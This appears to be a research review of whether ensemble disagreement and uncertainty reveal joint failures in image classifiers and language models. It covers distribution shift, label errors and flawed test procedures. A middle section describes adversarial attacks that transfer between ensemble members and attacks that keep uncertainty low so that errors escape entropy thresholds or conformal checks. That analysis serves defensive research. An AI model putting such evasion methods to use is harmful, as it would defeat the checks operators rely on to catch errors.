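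The cascade responded differently to gradual changes, which Mitra and colleagues tested with 30-frame sequences in which blur, snow or another disturbance slowly changes the picture. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell to between 80% and 85%, so its errors roughly doubled or more, yet it sent only 34% to 39% of these images to the large network, compared with 51% of clean images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 74% to between 51% and 59%, while the share of images sent to the large network fell from 79% to about 60%.

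The small network was therefore confident more often while the cascade became less accurate. Its predictions also changed less from frame to frame, so an operator without labels might conclude that the inputs had become easier. Many of the cascade's extra errors may not have been joint failures, because the large network could have been right on images that never reached it. Even so, they show that a network trained to be unsure of its errors on clean data may not be unsure of its errors on changed data.

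In the bearing-fault study, the ensemble's accuracy varied widely with the kind of change. On the laboratory dataset, Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues held out each motor load in turn, and the ensemble was 100% accurate on three of the four loads and 92% accurate on the other. On the Jiangnan dataset, they held out each rotation speed instead, and accuracy was 41%, 27% and 25%. The entropy results described earlier come from the speed with the highest accuracy, 41%.

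The same study also found a promising signal in the disagreement between two models. Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues trained one model on how each vibration varies over time and another on its frequencies, then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the models' probabilities differed. This divergence equals the disagreement term for two equally weighted members. On the standard test, it gave an AURC of 0.287, compared with 0.365 for the combined model's entropy. It was also the only indicator in the study that moved in the direction expected in theory for unfamiliar inputs when the researchers compared the laboratory data with the Jiangnan data. They describe this part of their work as newer and less scrutinised than the rest. The result fits the view that members help most when they use different information, but an average error rate of 29% over all levels of coverage is still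 very high.

### How training affects agreement on errors

How the members were built may affect whether they visibly disagree on changed inputs. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) counted how often pairs of members gave the same wrong answer (wrong agreement) or two different wrong answers (wrong disagreement). The "data shifts" in the title are differences between two halves of the training data. The test images were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so the results do not show what happens when the inputs change.

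Hepburn and colleagues compared two kinds of ensemble. For the first, they trained two networks from the same starting weights on separate halves of the data, then blended their weights to make the members. For the second, they trained each member from different starting weights. In the table, the joint failure rate for pairs is the sum of wrong agreement and wrong disagreement.

| Network type and start | Wrong agreement | Wrong disagreement | Joint failure rate for pairs | Identical share of joint failures | Majority-vote accuracy |
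|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, same | 19.7% | 4.5% | 24.2% | 81% | 71.2% |
| ResNet, different | 10.5% | 8.1% | 18.6% | 56% | 77.5% |
| VGG, same | 19.6% | 4.3% | 23.9% | 82% | 71.6% |
| VGG, different | 11.2% | 7.6% | 18.8% | 60% | 77.4% |
| Simple network, same | 24.5% | 16.5% | 41.0% | 60% | 50.4% |
| Simple network, different | 18.5% | 20.6% | 39.1% | 47% | 52.1% |

These sums depend on which definition of wrong disagreement the study used. The printed formula also adds half a count when only one member is wrong, but the written definition and worked example do not. The table uses the written definition because the formula would imply that the average member was more accurate than the ensemble in every row, which is implausible.

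For ResNet and VGG, two common kinds of image network, training from different starting weights nearly halved how often two members gave the same wrong answer. When both members were wrong, they also disagreed more often, which made more of the remaining joint failures visible. Blended networks are bound to resemble one another, so the comparison probably exaggerates what an operator would gain by changing the starting weights alone. But with different starting weights, the ResNet and VGG pairs still gave the same wrong answer in more than half of their joint failures, and comparing answers would miss these even on unchanged inputs.

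### Why attacks transfer between members

Unlike fog or blur, an attacker can choose which inputs to affect. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier err. An alteration designed to fool one classifier often fools others too, which researchers call transfer.

Attacks transfer between classifiers because classifiers trained on similar data learn to rely on similar features. If two classifiers use the same fine texture to recognise a fox, disturbing that texture lowers both their scores for "fox". An attacker may therefore be able to fool an ensemble without access to any of its members, by developing the attack on a similar classifier.

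An attacker can also design one alteration to fool several classifiers at once. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, found that such attacks transferred consistently well to convolutional networks but less predictably to transformers, a newer architecture that can relate distant parts of an image. Attacks designed on several variants of a single network usually did worse. The review attributes this to the variants being too alike, which suggests that variety among classifiers can help an attacker as well as a defender.

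Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019) report in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* that attacks transfer more easily between models when the attacker will accept any wrong class than when the attacker wants a particular one. Different models are also unlikely to give the same wrong class for the same altered image, so an attack meant only to cause an error may leave ensemble members disagreeing, which gives the operator a warning to act on. That warning is lost if the attacker makes every member give the same wrong class.

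### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate

Standard attacks try to change the predicted class without trying to keep uncertainty low. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) tested two of them on a network that estimates uncertainty by classifying each image several times with different parts of the network switched off at random. The attacks caused misclassifications but also made the network much less certain, so an uncertainty threshold might have caught them. This is encouraging for cases where attackers don't know about the threshold.

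An attacker who knows that entropy is used to flag errors can aim for a wrong class and low entropy together. A good AUROC offers little protection, because it measures how often a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose an ensemble makes a confident shared error on one in 10,000 possible inputs. An operator might ignore such a rare failure in ordinary use. But if an attacker can find those inputs and submit nothing else, the ensemble will make a confident shared error on every input the attacker submits, even though its average performance on ordinary inputs hasn't changed.

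Methods with a statistical guarantee have the same weakness. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set will contain the right class at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The guarantee depends on new inputs resembling the labelled examples used to set the method up. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains that an attacker can break this assumption with a change too small to notice. The sets may then greatly overstate how certain the prediction is, or leave out the right class.

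Attackers can also do harm by raising uncertainty. The same paper notes that they can make prediction sets much larger while the sets still contain the right class. If an ensemble abstains when entropy is high, an attack that raises entropy would make it decline inputs that its members could have classified correctly. In a cascade, the attack would make the operator pay for extra calls to the expensive model.

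The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) warns that the resulting models must not adapt only to the alterations used in training. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, adversarial training also makes models less certain about unaltered inputs. If the threshold stayed fixed, an operator would then decline more of these inputs.

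### Whether diverse members make attacks harder

Defenders of ensembles argue that attacks are harder when the members differ and the operator rejects uncertain inputs. A single altered input must make every member choose the same wrong class with high confidence. Each added requirement can only reduce the number of inputs that work. The argument that this makes attacks harder is sound, but some inputs may still meet every requirement.

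Many training methods are designed to reduce that number further. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes two main aims: making members' outputs more varied and making attacks transfer less between them. Some methods train members to rank the wrong classes differently, and others are designed to reduce the overlap between the input changes that fool each member.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019) measured how much variety helps an ensemble when an attacker targets only one member. They altered ImageNet photographs with twelve attacks designed against the network MobileNet, whose accuracy then averaged 3.4%. Four other networks averaged between 79% and 89% on the same altered images. An ensemble of MobileNet and three of the others, chosen because their errors overlapped least, averaged 95%.

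The 95% is higher than the ensemble's 80.5% accuracy on unaltered images, probably because the researchers attacked only images that MobileNet had classified correctly. The result still shows a large benefit against attackers who don't know about the other members. But Liu and colleagues concede that a fixed ensemble is "just another target model" to an attacker with full knowledge. They say choosing a new ensemble for each input helped against informed attackers in a preliminary study.

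*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers with full access to every model in a pool. Its score is the number of differently altered versions of an input that an attacker needs to defeat a chosen share of the models, divided by the size of the pool. For example, defeating 85% of a pool of 20 means defeating 17 models. The score is 1/20, or 0.05, if one version defeats all 17, and 17/20, or 0.85, if each version defeats only one.

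On handwritten digits, a pool with several architectures scored substantially higher than pools whose models shared one architecture, and it kept an advantage when the attacker could make larger alterations. Mixing architectures can therefore make attacks harder even when the attacker knows every model. But the attacker did not have to keep the models' uncertainty low, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection a rejection threshold adds.

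The score is also an imperfect guide to joint failure. An attacker who wants every member of an ensemble to fail together needs a single altered version of the input that defeats them all. If the minimum number of versions needed to defeat every member is two or more, no single alteration within the permitted size can do this. But the researchers' search may return more versions than necessary, so a result of two or more does not rule out a single version that works. The experiment also counted a model as defeated whenever its answer changed, so defeated models could still have disagreed with one another, which would have warned the operator.

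Shared training reduced the protection. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took 20 varied digit classifiers and trained them further on 240,000 images labelled by a single "teacher" network. The number of versions needed to defeat 85% of the pool fell substantially, but the attacker's success rate against individual classifiers barely changed, so testing each classifier separately would have missed the new weakness. The researchers report a similar pattern for language models. Pools of models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or a Claude model had lower estimated scores than the pools they came from. An operator who combines models from several companies may therefore get less protection than expected if those models learned from the same teacher.

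## How far the measurements can be trusted

A link between uncertainty and joint failure can appear or disappear for reasons that have little to do with the classifiers. A test set may contain too few joint failures for a reliable estimate, or its labels may be wrong. The test procedure may make the classifiers' answers depend on one another, and a correlation may change only because the error rate changes.

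### Too few joint failures to count

In the entropy-bin experiment, each bin holds 1,250 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. If two networks have a 0.2% chance of failing together on each image in a bin, the bin would contain 2.5 joint failures on average. By chance, about one such bin in twelve would contain none, and about one in nine would contain five or more.

With k joint failures, the 95% interval for the joint failure rate extends roughly 1.96/√k times the rate on either side. Reducing that margin to half the rate takes about 15 joint failures, or about 7,700 inputs at a rate of 0.2%. The EMNIST bins, with 8,200 images each, are just large enough, but the CIFAR-10 bins would have to be six times larger.

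A count of zero is also weak evidence. If n inputs produce no joint failures, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would still produce no joint failures about 5% of the time. A bin of 1,250 images with no joint failures therefore rules out only rates above 0.24%.

Correlations are just as unreliable when errors are rare. If two networks misclassify the same three images in a CIFAR-10 bin and no others, ρ is 1. If one of the three differs, ρ is 0.67, and if either network makes no errors, ρ is undefined. Gottschalk and colleagues averaged ten runs and report standard errors of about 0.01, so training new networks would hardly change their table. But every CIFAR-10 run used the same test images, and a new set of images could change the values in the lowest-entropy bins by more than these standard errors. The low correlations at high entropy are more reliable,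 since errors should be plentiful there.

Tests of language models are usually smaller still. The 17 mathematics problems that all of Chen's models missed are just enough to estimate how often the models all fail together, but too few to study how that rate varies with uncertainty. If Chen had split the 330 problems into halves by uncertainty, the difference would have been significant at the 5% level only if at least 13 of the 17 were in one half. The five programming problems that every model missed would narrowly fail to reach that level even if all five were in the same half.

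Proving that two classifiers have nearly uncorrelated errors takes far more data. Suppose a manufacturer must show that a system fails on fewer than one input in a million. Testing the whole system takes about 3 million inputs without a failure. If the system consists of two independent classifiers and fails only when both do, each needs a failure rate of one in a thousand, which takes about 3,700 failure-free inputs per classifier to show.

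That saving depends on the errors being independent, and Gottschalk and colleagues show that testing for independence uses it up. For a tolerated failure rate p_tol, the correlation must be no larger than about √p_tol, or 0.001 here. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n, so showing this with 95% confidence takes

n ≈ 1.96² / p_tol = 3.84 / p_tol,

or 3.84 million inputs. (Gottschalk and colleagues print 2.71 instead of 3.84, which is the value for a one-sided test, but the conclusion is the same.) The requirement is so high because two independent classifiers with these failure rates would fail together only about four times in 3.84 million inputs. Evidence about the correlation comes from the same rare events that a direct test would have to count.

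Even a very weak correlation between two networks' errors greatly increases the amount of labelled data needed for testing. In the most favourable case considered for a self-driving car, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labelled video frames. Two networks would need 52 million if their errors were independent, but 37 billion if the errors had a correlation of 0.01.

### When the label is wrong

Wrong labels can make correct answers look like confident shared errors, which favours the view that uncertainty misses joint failures. Wrong labels can also hide real shared errors. If a photograph of a fox is labelled "dog" and the ensemble members learned from training labels with the same mistake, they may answer "dog" too, and their confident shared error then counts as a success.

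Several teams have checked ImageNet's labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites an earlier estimate that 5.83% are wrong, and reports an expert review of every remaining mistake by leading models. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports that the best models had error rates of about 11% on the original labels and 9% on a corrected set. Human raters who reviewed the models' supposed mistakes found fewer clear ones as models became more accurate, and could not decide on some of the rest. Meding and colleagues, whose networks were much less accurate, attributed only a small part of shared errors to wrong labels. These findings can both be right, because accurate models make fewer real mistakes while the wrong labels stay in the test set.

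In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) come closest to auditing confident joint failures. They flagged an ImageNet label as suspect when two leading models both confidently contradicted it, so every flagged image was by definition a joint failure of the two. Trained annotators then checked 1,000 flagged images. Among those that an older automatic method, confident learning, had not flagged, the label was wrong in 66.5%. The more confident the models were, the more likely it was that the label was wrong and the joint failure was not real.

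The 66.5% is probably too high as an estimate of plainly wrong labels. The annotators could see both models' predictions and consult language models, which may have inclined them to side with the classifiers. Hao and colleagues also count images that show several objects as label errors, though the original label for such an image can be defensible. They report that the accuracy of a combination of two other leading models rose from 90.1% to 96.3% on the cleaned data. Part of this gain would occur even if some of the removed images were labeled correctly, because strong models share errors and removing images that one pair gets wrong raises another pair's score.

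In other data, wrong labels explain a much smaller share of errors. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compared the answer key for 1,065 text-classification items with the answers of an independent language model. The two differed on 37 items, which accounted for only 11% of a classifier's errors. This comparison would have missed any mistakes that the language model shared with the key.

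Wrong labels can cause a small share of one classifier's apparent errors but a large share of an ensemble's apparent joint failures, because adding members removes real joint failures but not those caused by wrong labels. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong and every member counts as wrong on those inputs. If one member errs on 10% of the correctly labelled inputs, wrong labels cause about 9% of its apparent errors. If three such members fail together on 2% of the correctly labelled inputs, wrong labels cause about a third of their apparent joint failures. If the three err independently, each at the same 10% rate, that share rises to 91%.

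Automatic checks do not reliably find label errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reviewed the labels of 40,000 scanned pages and found 11.8% wrong or doubtful. Confident learning, which compares each label with a model's probabilities, underestimated that rate by a factor of two to six and found less than a quarter of the bad labels.

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) examined MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), every readable answer from three models was the same option, but the answer key listed a different one. They call these questions only candidates for label errors, because the models also share real mistakes. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after random shuffling. Without human review,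 we can't tell how many of the 134 are shared model mistakes rather than errors in the answer key.

Their work also shows that a software error can hide joint failures. An early version of their program sometimes filled in a model's answer from the answer key. Fixing the error multiplied the number of unanimous contradictions by eleven.

Faulty answer keys may also affect some of the evidence for confident shared errors. Ding reports that all four models missed the same six science questions, and that for one of these the key lists B while every model chose D. As with the grading mistakes in Liu's panel, the errors are so few that correcting one or two noticeably changes the results.

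### Label errors in numerical estimates

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested directly whether faulty answer keys explain shared error. Its 15 models answered 529 Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The study measured each error in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

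For each problem, the study averaged each model's errors over many answers. These averages had a correlation of 0.83 between models. Problems with extremely large or small answers inflate that figure, and more robust measures give 0.64 to 0.67. All the models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Removing this trend left a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, so the models' errors have much more in common than the trend alone.

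The audit flagged a problem when the models roughly agreed with one another but differed from the answer key by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32. It flagged 29 problems, or 5.5%. Four had answers that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

Removing all 29 reduced the typical error shared by the models from 1.414 to 1.339 orders of magnitude, or from a factor of 26 to a factor of 22. Some of that small improvement was inevitable, because the audit selected problems with large shared errors. Faulty keys of the kind the audit could detect are therefore not the main source of shared error in this study. The audit could not detect a faulty key when the models' answers varied widely or agreed with the key.

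This reassurance does not extend to classifiers. When nearly every numerical estimate is wrong by some amount, a few faulty answer keys have little effect on the typical size of the error. But a joint failure either occurs or doesn't, so each faulty key can add a whole failure to the count. If 5.5% of the keys in a classification test were wrong, they alone could produce a joint failure rate of 5.5%, slightly above the rate Chen measured on competition mathematics.

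### Seeds, prompts and answer letters

Language models that lack the same piece of knowledge should all fail the questions that depend on it, so each model in an ensemble would get those questions all right or all wrong. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* looked for such groups of questions and found that faults in the test procedure can produce similar groups. The paper did not examine how strongly two models' errors correlate, but the same faults can affect that measurement too.

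The study first asked one model the same questions in repeated passes, marked each answer right or wrong, and computed the eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between questions. An eigenvalue larger than random noise would produce is a sign that the model tends to get a group of questions right in the same passes and wrong in the same passes. The model's knowledge does not change between passes, so any such group must come from the procedure.

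The study detected no groups in twelve runs where every answer had its own random seed. It did detect groups in three other runs, one where all the questions in a pass shared a seed and two where they shared a set of worked examples in the prompt.

A seed determines the random numbers that a program uses to choose words. When every question in a pass has the same seed, a draw that favours the letter B on one question can favour it on all of them. The program then tends to get the questions whose correct answer is B right together, and the others wrong. Each question's answers still occur with the right frequencies, so checking questions one at a time does not reveal the fault.

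The same mistake could invalidate a measurement of joint failure. If a model is wrong on a question half the time, two independent answers would both be wrong 25% of the time. Two answers generated with the same prompt and seed would be identical, so both would be wrong 50% of the time and they would never disagree.

Answer letters cause a similar problem across models. In the study, 24 models answered the same 500 multiple-choice questions four times, with each option moved to a new letter each time. The largest pattern beyond overall ability followed the letter of the right answer, with correlations between arrangements of 0.60 to 0.64 by letter and −0.06 to 0.16 by question. Much of the pattern came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose A in 81% of its replies in the original arrangement. Anyone who saw only that arrangement might have concluded that the models lacked knowledge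 about a particular group of questions.

One remedy is to count a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all four arrangements. A model that guesses with a fixed preference among letters passes this test on at most one question in 256. After this correction, only a marginal pattern remained, which depended on two pairs of near-duplicate models and on Llama-3.2-1B. But in simulations within one model, the method detected a shared factor affecting nine questions at most a quarter of the time, so the study does not rule out shared knowledge gaps on a few questions.

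A model's preference for certain option letters can also make a guess look like knowledge, because a model that keeps choosing one letter has low entropy whatever the question. When Ding reordered the options, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every arrangement on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Letter preferences therefore cast some doubt on all multiple-choice evidence collected with a single arrangement of options, but not on the image experiments or on mathematics problems with free answers.

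### Error rates change the correlation

The conditional failure rate can stay the same while the correlation changes greatly. The two tables below show how two classifiers might perform on 1,000 easy inputs and 1,000 hard ones.

| Easy inputs | Second wrong | Second right |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong | 10 | 10 |
| First right | 10 | 970 |

| Hard inputs | Second wrong | Second right |
|---|---|---|
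| First wrong | 200 | 200 |
| First right | 200 | 400 |

In both tables, when the first classifier is wrong, the second is also wrong half the time. If their errors were independent, that rate would be 2% on the easy inputs and 40% on the hard ones, so the correlation is higher on the easy inputs (0.49) than on the hard ones (0.17). Yet joint failures are 20 times as common on the hard inputs.

In the entropy-bin experiment, the fall in correlation therefore exaggerates the fall in the conditional failure rate. But error rates alone cannot explain why the correlation falls. A correlation close to 1 at low entropy means that when one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. At high entropy, that would be true only if both networks were wrong on nearly every image.

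When two models have different error rates, the share of one model's errors that the other also makes depends on whose errors are counted. *EpiLens* (2026) used two Gemini models to label 122 epidemiology papers, running each model five times and counting a paper as wrong if any run differed from the manual labels. When labeling the papers' geography, the stronger model was wrong on 12 papers and the weaker on 23, and both were wrong on 11. The weaker model failed on 92% of the papers that the stronger one got wrong, while the stronger failed on only 48% of those that the weaker got wrong. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.61, and it would have been only 0.69 even if the weaker model had made all 12 of the stronger model's errors.

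The same two models were wrong much more often when they judged whether a paper's data were accessible. The stronger model was wrong on 57 papers, the weaker on 72, and both on 46. The weaker model failed on 81% of the stronger one's errors, compared with the 59% expected if their errors were independent. The overlap for geography was much further above chance, at 92% compared with an expected 19%.

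### Evidence that is still missing

The most useful missing figure is the number of joint failures at each level of uncertainty. Gottschalk and colleagues' table gives the correlation in each entropy bin but not the counts, and such counts are hard to find for other ensembles. If a study reported the number of inputs, each member's errors, the joint failures and the identical failures for each bin, readers could calculate the joint failure rate, the conditional failure rate and the correlation. The closest substitute is the earlier comparison of entropy with Pishehvar and colleagues' difficulty baseline on school mathematics, which covers only one pair of models.

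Current large models are also poorly covered. Ding's comparison, the closest test of confident errors across companies, is small. Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Claude model in it, reached at least 80% self-agreement on 88% of 48 science questions, and its most common answer was wrong on 36% of those. Ding took only ten answers per question and could not control how randomly the model chose its words. Better models will also make these measurements harder because they fail together on fewer questions. Researchers will need larger test sets, and faulty answer keys are likely to make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

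Hao and colleagues have partly met the need for audited image labels. For language models, they used GPT-4o to judge the suspect labels, but it may make the same errors it was meant to catch. In a stronger audit, people would answer the questions on which an ensemble confidently contradicts the answer key, mixed with ordinary questions, without seeing the key or the models' answers.
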